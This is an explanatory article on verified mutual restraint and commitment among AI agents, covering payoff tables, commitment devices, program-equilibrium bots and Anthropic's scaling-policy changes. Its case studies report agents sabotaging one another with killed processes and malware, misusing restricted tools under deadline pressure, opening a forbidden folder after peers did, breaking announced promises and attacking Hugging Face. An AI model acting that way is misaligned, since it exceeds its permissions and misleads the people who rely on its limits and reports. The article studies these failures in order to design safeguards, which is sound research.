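# Verified mutual restraint and commitments among AI systems

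## Restraint, commitment and verification

Verified mutual restraint is an arrangement in which each AI system gives up an action that would benefit it, on condition that the others do the same, and each can check whether the others have done so. The alternative is a self-imposed limit, which a system keeps whatever the others do. Research on both draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on computer security, which provides ways to check what a machine is running. The subject has become more important in practice as companies deploy AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that plan, act through software tools and observe the result in a loop. These agents increasingly interact with agents that belong to someone else.

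### Two agents on one cluster

Suppose two companies rent the same computing cluster and each runs an agent on it, A and B. Each agent has its own block of processors and a long job to finish. Each has also found a way around the scheduler, the program that divides up the processors, and could take over part of the other's block, which the cluster's rules forbid. If only one agent does this, it finishes early and the other falls far behind. If both do, their jobs keep interrupting each other, and both finish later than if they had stayed inside their own blocks.

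Cooperating here means staying inside one's own block, and defecting means taking processors from the other. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its four payoffs have standard letters: T = 3 for defecting alone, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B.

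A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, because a cooperating agent gains 1 by switching to defection, whatever the other agent does. The case matters because both agents would prefer the 2 they each get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they each get from mutual defection.

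The payoffs stand for whatever an agent's training and instructions lead it to pursue. An agent with a strong enough trained aversion to breaking the cluster's rules would have different payoffs and might not face a dilemma. Experiments are therefore needed to show how closely actual agents resemble A and B, and some early results come close to the example. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had several agents compete for a small "fast lane" of cheap processor time, where an agent could pay a fee to secure its place. Some agents repeatedly captured the lane and left others with unfinished jobs. Warnings and instructions to behave fairly often did not prevent this when nothing in the environment enforced them.

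According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had three agents on one machine rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. In some runs the agents noticed the clash and asked a human to step in. In others they disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and wrote self-replicating malware. Anthropic set up the conflict on purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such clashes occur in ordinary use.

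### Commitment, credibility and verification

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that A and B already know everything about the game, so better understanding or communication does not change their incentive to defect. They remain in the dilemma because they lack a way to commit.

A commitment is a step a party takes now that makes a later action certain, or leaves the party worse off for departing from it. For example, A's owner might delete the credentials A would need to get around the scheduler. A commitment is credible when the other party has good reason to expect it to hold, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats a commitment as having value only if it is credible. Deleting the credentials binds A completely, but if B's owner has no evidence of the deletion, B has no reason to act on it. B may also make the opposite error and believe an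 assurance that binds nobody.

Verification narrows both gaps. It means establishing, from evidence that does not depend on the committed party's word, that a limit is in place or that the party has kept it. B's owner could inspect A's permissions before the job starts to check that the limit is in place, or read the cluster's logs afterwards to check that A kept it. Only the earlier inspection can spare B the loss. Commitments can also gain some credibility from a long record of good conduct or from a penalty large enough to make defection pointless.

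### Who accepts the limit, and who can check it

Discussions of AI restraint often conflate whether other systems accept the same limit with whether anyone besides the system and its owner can check it. These two questions have independent answers, so there are four kinds of limit.

| | Nobody else can check | Others can check |
|---|---|---|
| **One system accepts it** | Private and alone: an instruction in A's configuration | Checked and alone: a gate that blocks A's forbidden calls |
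| **All systems accept it** | Promised by all: A and B announce that they will stay in their blocks | Checked and accepted by all: both run under a rule that each can confirm |

Most limits on today's agents are private instructions. Agent A's owner writes "use only your own processors" into A's configuration, and agent B's owner never sees it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list this among the basic risks when agents of different organisations interact, since neither side can inspect the other's design, settings or running state. They argue that an organisation that configures its agents to limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to those that do not. They conclude that voluntary restraint is not an effective answer and that the shared framework has to enforce the limit.

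An agent's limits can be checkable even if no one else adopts them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate, the Airlock, between an agent and its tools. The owner writes the limits as a logical formula. A travel-booking agent's limits might be to spend at most 2,000, disclose information only to the consulate, and book no hotel rated below 7. With every call, the agent submits a proof that the call respects the formula. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct; otherwise it returns the reason and the agent tries again. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one may be hard, so the trusted part can stay simple. A's owner could put such a gate in front of the scheduler and show B's owner the formula. B's owner would still need evidence that A could not bypass the gate, and B would be as free to defect as before.

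Promises are the reverse case, since everyone accepts the limit and nobody can confirm it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how nine language models treat them. A model received the full rules of a game, a public announcement of its own next move and the announcements of the other players, and then chose its actual move in private. The researchers define the incentive to break the promise as

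Γ = (best payoff available if the others keep their word) − (payoff from keeping one's own).

When A and B both promise to stay in their blocks, Γ = 3 − 2 = 1 for each. Across six games with groups of three to five players, the models did not make the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios.

The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make. The 56.6% figure also includes departures that did the group no harm or even helped it, so it is not a rate of broken restraint. A more relevant result for A and B is that in the games with only two possible moves, the models took individually profitable departures more than 70% of the time.

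A follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models state a private plan, then make an announcement, then act, over ten rounds. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as mere talk. The resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted to the end. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a good record in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next.

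The clearest designs so far for limits that everyone accepts and can check are built into the infrastructure. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared platform ration the resource through prices or quotas, with automatic cut-offs when total use passes a threshold. On the cluster, this would mean a scheduler that neither agent can bypass, under rules that both owners have agreed to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a less centralized design, in which the owner of a computing device could lock it to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner could not lift the rules during that period, and the device could prove to others that it was locked. Two parties could each agree to lock their devices if the other did the same. They could also agree to renew well before the lock expires, so that a failure to renew would give the other side some warning.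 The proposal binds the hardware's owners, and it constrains an AI agent only through the machines the agent runs on.

Both questions are matters of degree. For example, five of six agents may accept a limit, and a log may record only some uses of the processors.

### Forms of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues draw three distinctions among commitment devices, one of which is between soft devices, which change the payoffs, and hard devices, which remove options. For the cluster, deleting the credentials is a hard device, and a fine for taking the other's processors would be a soft one. If the fine is certain and larger than 1, defection pays less than 2 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperation becomes the better reply in both cases.

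A commitment device may be unilateral, where one agent can put it into force alone, or multilateral, where several have to consent, as with a legal contract. The commitment it supports may be unconditional or depend on what others do. Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because they require only some control over one's own options, but they do not solve the prisoner's dilemma. If A is bound to cooperate whatever B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B defects. Under a conditional commitment, where A is bound to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates.

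It is difficult for A to commit to showing restraint if and only if B does, because they move at the same time and A has not yet observed B's choice. An enforceable contract can get around this, and so can programs that read each other before acting. In either case, the commitment is only as good as the evidence about B, so conditional commitment depends on verification.

Separate conditional commitments can add up to a joint one. Dafoe and colleagues give an example from American politics that is a useful analogy here. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state commits to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same, so nobody has to impose the result on all of them at once.

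The distinction also applies when A and B both stay in their blocks. Each may have a self-imposed limit, or each may have made its restraint conditional on the other's, and an outside observer sees no difference until one lapses. If the limits are self-imposed, the other agent keeps cooperating and gets 0. Conditional restraint ends on both sides. This protects the agent that kept its word, but it also means a false alarm can end an arrangement that both were honouring.

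### Commitment devices open to AI systems

Dafoe and colleagues name four sources of commitment that rely on some social infrastructure: reputation, delegation to a trusted party, contracts and hardware. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, asks which commitment devices would work for highly capable AI systems with no authority above them. She sets three tests, and no candidate clearly passes them all. A device should support a wide range of agreements, it should not depend on one particular way of building AI, and the benefits of cooperation should outweigh the burden of using it.

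**Mutually transparent architectures.** Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems will have designs compact enough for one system to read another's source code and see what it would do, as early writing on AI safety often assumed. Current methods instead produce very large trained networks that are about as opaque as brains. Even a system that can interpret some of another's decisions may be unable to predict its conduct in a particular bargain. Inspection can also miss what a system did earlier. For example, system A might pass every test after leaving a script on the cluster that takes system B's processors at midnight. As a partial solution, a reader of the essay's forum version, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, suggested that two agents that cannot interpret each other could still exchange copies and run them through invented situations, including ones that offer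 a chance to betray.

In **centralized arbitration**, several systems could jointly build a much more capable one whose only job is to judge whether a party means to keep its commitments. It would not need to punish anyone. Running it might use more resources than the parties gain from cooperating, and even a much more capable system might be unable to judge their intentions. Leskelä compares this to humans' mostly unsuccessful attempts to work out what the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* do.

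In a decentralized network, an agent that shares components with A and a history with B could vouch for each to the other. This takes fewer resources than using an arbitrator, but it works only where such links exist.

**Automated mechanisms.** A script that suspends both jobs as soon as either agent leaves its block is easy to understand because it makes no further judgements. But triggers this simple cannot express complicated agreements, and they misfire when something unforeseen happens. Leskelä cites false alarms in nuclear deterrence as an example.

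A's owner could use strategic delegation, handing the cluster work to another agent whose only goal is to keep the cluster running smoothly, so it would have no reason to defect. B's owner would then need to verify that agent's goal, which may be no easier than verifying A.

Agents that expect to meet again have a reason to protect their reputations, since others can punish them later for defecting. That reason weakens as the stakes rise, because an agent that plans to defect once, when it matters most, has a strong incentive to behave well until then.

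Leskelä adds that commitment devices that need the other side's help work better for promises than for threats. A party that would gain from a promise will work to confirm it, while the target of a threat has little reason to help make it believable. Automated mechanisms are the exception, since they suit destructive threats well. Leskelä argues her case without experiments, but her doubts about transparency apply directly to agents built on today's language models.

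### Why states and firms are only analogies

Much of the theory about these arrangements comes from studies of states, companies and people. The payoff table still applies when the parties are AI systems, but the assumptions about who is making the commitment do not.

When a company signs an agreement, its agent still has to interpret that agreement when it acts. An owner may sincerely commit to fair dealing while its agent bargains in bad faith, a problem Reid and colleagues call the specification-execution gap. They compare the agent to an employee who ignores instructions, but note three differences. An agent does not know the organisation's standards unless someone supplies them, faces no real consequences for breaking them, and may interpret a task in a way no employee would. A fine on the owner therefore deters the agent only if the owner changes how the agent behaves.

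Leskelä adds that humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judging one another, while separately trained AI systems may have nothing comparable. In other respects AI systems are easier to check than any government, since an owner can copy an agent, rerun it and open its code to inspection. But as *Conditional Recall* notes, code can change after the inspection. Arms inspectors can expect a missile count to stay roughly right for a while, whereas A's owner could swap in a different model between the inspection and A's next call to the scheduler.

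## Limits an AI system sets for itself

A self-imposed limit needs nobody else's agreement, so an AI system or its owner can adopt one at any time. The argument that such limits are less reliable than verified mutual restraint has three premises:

1. The limit costs the system that keeps it, while others gain from it.
2. The pressure to drop the limit falls on that system alone.
3. Other systems cannot tell whether it is keeping the limit, so they cannot rely on it.

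All three objections describe agents A and B on the shared cluster fairly well, but each can be answered, and for some purposes the self-imposed limit is the better option.

### What the limit costs

Suppose A stays inside its own block of processors whatever B does. By the payoff table, this limit lowers A's payoff by 1 whether B cooperates or defects. It raises B's payoff by 2 in both cases, from 0 to 2 if B cooperates and from 1 to 3 if B defects.

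These figures leave out any value A places on restraint itself. Suppose A's training has given it an aversion to breaking the cluster's rules, so that staying inside its block is worth an extra v to it. Cooperating now gives A 2 + v against a cooperator and v against a defector, while defecting still gives it 3 and 1. If v is greater than T − R, which is 1, A does better by cooperating in both cases. A therefore keeps the limit without needing a partner or a penalty, even when nobody is watching.

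But v has to exceed the temptation in every situation A meets. If taking B's processors were worth 10 one night instead of 3, v would have to be greater than 8. Nobody can read v off a trained network, and it may not be stable, since the honesty of Shi and colleagues' models varied so much from game to game.

If v is large enough, though, a self-imposed limit protects outsiders better than a conditional one. Suppose the tempting processors belong to a third company, C, and A and B have each agreed to leave them alone as long as the other does. If B breaks the agreement, A's obligation lapses too, and C may lose processors to both agents. If A's limit is self-imposed, C loses them only to B. Conditional restraint works by threatening to withdraw cooperation from whoever defects, but when the agreement protects a third party, withdrawing cooperation can harm that party rather than the defector.

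### Why an unconditional promise does not move the other party

A's unconditional promise to cooperate leaves B with the same reason to defect as before, and better evidence about A's limit does not change this. Let p be the probability, in B's estimate, that A will cooperate. B then expects

- 2p from cooperating, and
- 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from defecting.

The difference is 1 for every value of p. Even if A proved that it will cooperate, B would still gain 1 by taking A's processors. A's promise doesn't make B lose anything for taking them, because A will cooperate either way.

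Being unable to check A's self-imposed limit therefore makes no difference to a purely self-interested B, which would defect anyway. It does matter to a B that dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner. Suppose B incurs a penalty of g for defecting against a cooperator and none for defecting against a defector. B then cooperates if p, the probability it assigns to A cooperating, is greater than 1/g. With g = 2, B has to think A is more likely than not to cooperate. A private limit may leave p below that threshold, but if B could inspect the same limit, both sides could end up cooperating without any conditional promise.

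Self-imposed limits lack evidence only when they are private. An owner can make a limit checkable without asking anyone else to adopt it, as with the proof-checking gate between an agent and its tools. Even a limit that nobody can see may hold, and other systems then benefit from it although they can't plan around it.

### Pressure to drop the limit

If B is cooperating, A can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by abandoning a self-imposed limit. Under a conditional arrangement, B can check whether A has kept the limit before acting, and defects if A has not. As long as B finds out in time, abandoning the limit lowers A's payoff from 2 to 1, so A has an incentive to keep it.

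Some evidence suggests that pressure on a single agent weakens its limits. PropensityBench, a test by Scale AI and academic collaborators, gives a model a multi-step task, some tools it may use and others it may not, and then reduces the time or number of steps allowed. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows*, models misused the restricted tools 18.6% of the time on average under low pressure and more than twice as often under high pressure. These figures include no comparison with limits that agents share. An agent in a mutual arrangement would also face pressure from deadlines, and the arrangement would help only if the agent expected its partner to notice a violation and respond.

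### An agent that watched its teammates change their minds

*AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security software company Check Point, describes the company's 2026 experiment on social pressure. An agent assigned to a finance team had instructions not to use one data folder, but the report it had to write required a file in that folder. It could obey only by reporting the obstacle and asking for help. Ten teammates posted updates to a shared board, which the agent checked before every step. A leading language model, which Laurmaa does not name, ran the agent. The researchers scripted every message from the teammates, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times, changing only one thing between conditions.

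| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Baseline in the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that a brief look cost less than three blocked tickets | 9% | 33% |
| Asked for the return of an earlier favour | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed with the rule, then reported opening the folder | 48% | 33% |
| Four did so | 74% | 44% |
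| Eight did so | 98% | 44% |

Arguments for breaking the rule made the agent more likely to keep it. When a teammate said the agent was choosing the worse option, it replied that the rule was "categorical". Other teammates first posted that they would obey the rule, then posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and made no requests, but the agent often did the same. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information, while a teammate who argues for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as a source of pressure.

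In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate's conduct as a reason. It gave no explanation about 90% of the time, and otherwise cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. Seeing eight colleagues open the folder may have convinced the agent that the message was true, in which case it did not knowingly break the rule.

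Check Point tuned the scenario to make the agent start out undecided, with a violation rate of about 50%, so the baselines don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. An agent more averse to breaking rules might have changed its behavior much less. The article also ends by promoting a Check Point product that blocks actions such as opening a restricted folder, so the company has an interest in the finding. The comparisons within each series are still informative, because only the teammates' messages changed. A rise from 44% to 98% over hundreds of runs is too large to be explained by chance.

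The agent's owner had written an unconditional limit that did not mention teammates, but the agent's compliance still depended on its peers. The agent also did not behave like a party to a sensible conditional commitment. When B defects on the cluster, A loses the benefit it was getting in return for its restraint, whereas the finance agent lost nothing when its teammates opened a folder. A well-designed conditional commitment also lapses only on good evidence, but the agent acted on messages that it could not check and that anyone able to post to the board could have written.

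A limit that depends on peers in this way can collapse across a whole group. Suppose eleven agents like this one shared a board, and each had a 44% chance of opening the folder unprompted. About five would open it, and on Check Point's figures, five reversals would raise the remaining agents' chance above 74%. This is an extrapolation from a tuned scenario, but in a follow-up condition, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also gave "peers doing it" among its reasons for continuing.

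Verification would partly help. If agents accepted only verified reports of a violation, forged or mistaken reports could not start a collapse, though a true one still could. Laurmaa recommends enforcing access rules outside the model, where messages from other agents cannot change them. The owner could have locked the folder without anyone else's agreement, and the lock would have worked whatever the teammates did.

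### An analogy from developers: Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have publicly set limits on themselves. Their experience is only an analogy for an AI system limiting itself, because a company has staff and investors, and its limits concern which models it trains and releases. But it shows what happens to a one-sided pledge over several years of competition.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company said it would pause training and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The safeguards Anthropic will maintain include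 its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. This evidence made a weak case for asking others to act. The company also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. For example, RAND, a research organisation, says its highest security standard for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is "currently not possible".

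In the policy document, Anthropic also warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This goes further than the claim that restraint disadvantages whoever adopts it. On the cluster, A's limit always helps B, whereas Anthropic argues that one-sided restraint could leave everyone worse off by giving the lead to the least careful competitor. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but that does not make it wrong. It depends on how close behind the careless competitors are.

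*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a subtler pressure to conclude that a limit does not apply. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, with little public benefit. Karnofsky, who led the revision, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. An AI agent that decides for itself whether its limit covers an action could face the same pressure. It could avoid the restriction, without ever breaking the limit, by judging that the limit does not apply.

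*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, concludes that Anthropic's commitments had always been conditional in principle and that the revision changed the starting point. A footnote in the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will add stricter ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would often lead to the same conduct if every company could see exactly what the others were doing, but when they cannot, Anthropic's conduct depends on the starting point.

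Critics objected most to the gap between the pledge and the way people had understood it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. By the definition of commitment used here, he is right, except to the extent that breaking the pledge would damage the company's reputation. Karnofsky replies that he never expected the policy to work mainly through voluntary pauses and had always written about escape clauses. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

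The damage may extend to other companies' promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance they prefer an honest statement of limits to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

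The policy did have some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing its own staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example. So a one-sided limit can spread by example, which the payoff table leaves out. However, it was mostly the less demanding part that spread. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow down alone because of such a policy.

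He also rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of the industry, because some companies close to the frontier would see another's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma also takes advantage of a cooperator, so his objection makes most sense as a claim about what those companies would do if everyone offered to stop. If a company prefers a race to a joint pause, its payoff from mutual defection (P) is higher than its payoff from mutual cooperation (R), and no conditional offer will change its mind. Verified mutual restraint requires both sides to have the opposite preference, and some developers may not.

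### The pacing proposal of September 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was describing something close to verified mutual restraint among developers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Anthropic said the leading companies would have to take part and there would have to be a credible way to show they had slowed. The independent blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. Conditional commitments do have this weakness, because one holdout can release all the other parties, and a holdout becomes more likely as the condition names more parties.

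In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way to begin without waiting for everyone. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
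2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, admitting evaluators. Unlike a pledge to pause, this does not require a company to stop building, and it produces the evidence that later conditional agreements would need. Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would do the same, while Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the argument without promising anything specific.

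In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If he is right, commercial pressure weakens even a step designed to provide evidence when the company decides how much to show.

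The November essay also added a limit on Anthropic itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether. Amodei maintains that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

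Tech Trenches questions the evidence for Anthropic's claims of restraint. The company also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The author still believes some delay took place, because the company's share prospectus mentioned one and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule has no comparable support. It exempts research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

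Amodei does not present these measures as sufficient. He writes, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He is prepared to accept a much longer waiting period if competitors face the same rule. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but according to Tech Trenches it wants Congress to make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days.

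## Commitments that depend on the other system's program

Anthropic has offered to wait longer if its competitors face the same rule, but this conditional commitment rests on slow and partial evidence. Software can supply better evidence because one program can read another's instructions before acting. Game theorists model this as a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then outputs an action.

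On the cluster, the owners of A and B would each write a short program that decides whether their agent stays inside its own block. A's program can't observe B's action in advance, but it can read the program that will choose that action. The payoffs don't change. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner can gain by changing only their own program.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that the program could be, for example, an agent's own code, a smart contract, or a prompt that a language model interprets. So the large network behind A need not be readable, as long as a small readable program controls whether A can access B's processors. B's owner would also need evidence that the program it read is the one that runs, which the program game assumes.

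Making each program conditional on the other creates a circularity, because what A's program does depends on what B's does, which depends on what A's does. Researchers have found three ways to resolve this. A program can compare the other program's source code with its own, prove something about the other program, or run it.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest conditional program is CliqueBot:

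```
CliqueBot(other program):
    if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If both owners submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each side gets 2. If only one does, CliqueBot defects and the other owner gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, even though the agents meet only once and there is no later punishment. The rule is older than the term program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites four separate works that describe it, the earliest by McAfee in 1984 and the latest by Tennenholtz.

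Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce a pair of payoffs if and only if the pair is feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if some pair of strategies produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the most a player can secure when the other tries to minimize that player's payoff. On the cluster the minimax payoff is 1, because an agent can always defect.

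Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do much less equal bargains. If A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability 0.6, A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and B gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Two programs can sustain this bargain if each follows its agreed strategy when it recognises the other program and defects when it doesn't. A's owner has no reason to switch to another program, because B would then defect and A would get at most 1.

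Kalai and colleagues proved a related result, the commitment folk theorem, in 2010. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device, a rule that picks an action based on the other player's device. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the devices are deterministic, but the players may choose among them at random. The theorem states that in any two-player game, equilibria of a single commitment game can attain every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs, including pairs that need a joint lottery. Commitments are voluntary, so each player can play without one.

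Both theorems show that conditional commitments can support restraint, but neither gives a reason to expect the equal bargain rather than the one in which A's payoff is 1.2.

CliqueBot is too fragile to use. If B's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though their rules are the same in every way that matters. The owners could agree on an exact text in advance, but two companies that had never dealt with each other would not have done so.

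### Cooperating on proof

DupocBot tolerates differences in wording because it looks for a proof about what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues call the design DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". In outline:

```
DupocBot(other program):
    for every text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof that
        the other program cooperates with DupocBot:
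            cooperate
    if no such proof turns up: defect
```

If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. Its opponent can therefore get at most 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough. This result is hard to foresee because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the search looks certain to end without a proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% predicted defection.

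The reason is a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement "both copies cooperate". The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true", it can also prove C. A proof system usually cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable, but DupocBot's code makes this "if" statement true. If there is a proof of C within the length limit, each copy finds it and cooperates, because the proof shows that the other copy will cooperate. The proof system can prove this from the code, so it can also prove C.

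The rest of the argument goes as follows.

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, which asserts: "If there is a proof of Ψ, then both copies cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The proof system can then confirm that this proof exists. Since Ψ asserts that both copies cooperate if such a proof exists, the system can combine the two facts into a proof that both copies cooperate.
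3. The copies' code turns a proof of cooperation into actual cooperation. So if there is a proof of Ψ, both copies cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ asserts, so this reasoning has just proved Ψ.
4. A proof of Ψ therefore exists, and it follows from Ψ that both copies cooperate.

The self-referring sentence allows a finite proof, so neither copy has to imagine the other imagining it, and so on without end. The ordinary theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, whereas DupocBot only searches for proofs of up to k characters. In 2019, Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem that covers programs with such a limit.

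The same logic can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, which cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that the other will defect. CUPOD never exploits anyone, but two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, because a proof that both will defect causes both to defect. An owner who wants restraint to hold under inspection should therefore have the system defect by default and cooperate when it has evidence that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues give the same advice to human institutions that are about to open themselves to scrutiny, though the comparison to A and B is only an analogy.

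A program must be easy to analyse as well as cooperative for DupocBot to cooperate with it. If B's program would cooperate but is so complicated that no proof of this fits within k characters, DupocBot defects. Cooper and colleagues see this as a serious practical obstacle, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. The search for a proof is also slow, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds regardless of the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues leave open whether a practical version would run on an ordinary computer, and how much two versions could differ and still cooperate.

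The theory is also incomplete. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) built a general framework for programs that reason about each other's proofs, but they noted in 2021 that versions with limited computing power have yet to be proved. Critch and colleagues could not establish what happens when DupocBot meets CUPOD, although they suspect that DupocBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Both programs are a few lines long and completely visible, so even full transparency doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict the result.

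### Cooperating after a simulation

Caspar Oesterheld's program from 2019 needs no proofs. It runs the other program and copies what it does, with one addition to stop the process from going on forever:

```
SimulatingBot(other program):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the other program against SimulatingBot
               and do whatever it does
```

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. A's copy will probably run B's copy, which will probably run A's copy again, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of stopping the chain by cooperating outright, so the chain has ten runs on average. Each earlier run then copies the cooperation of the run it started, so two copies always cooperate.

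A program that always defects can exploit only the outright cooperation. It gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which comes to

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

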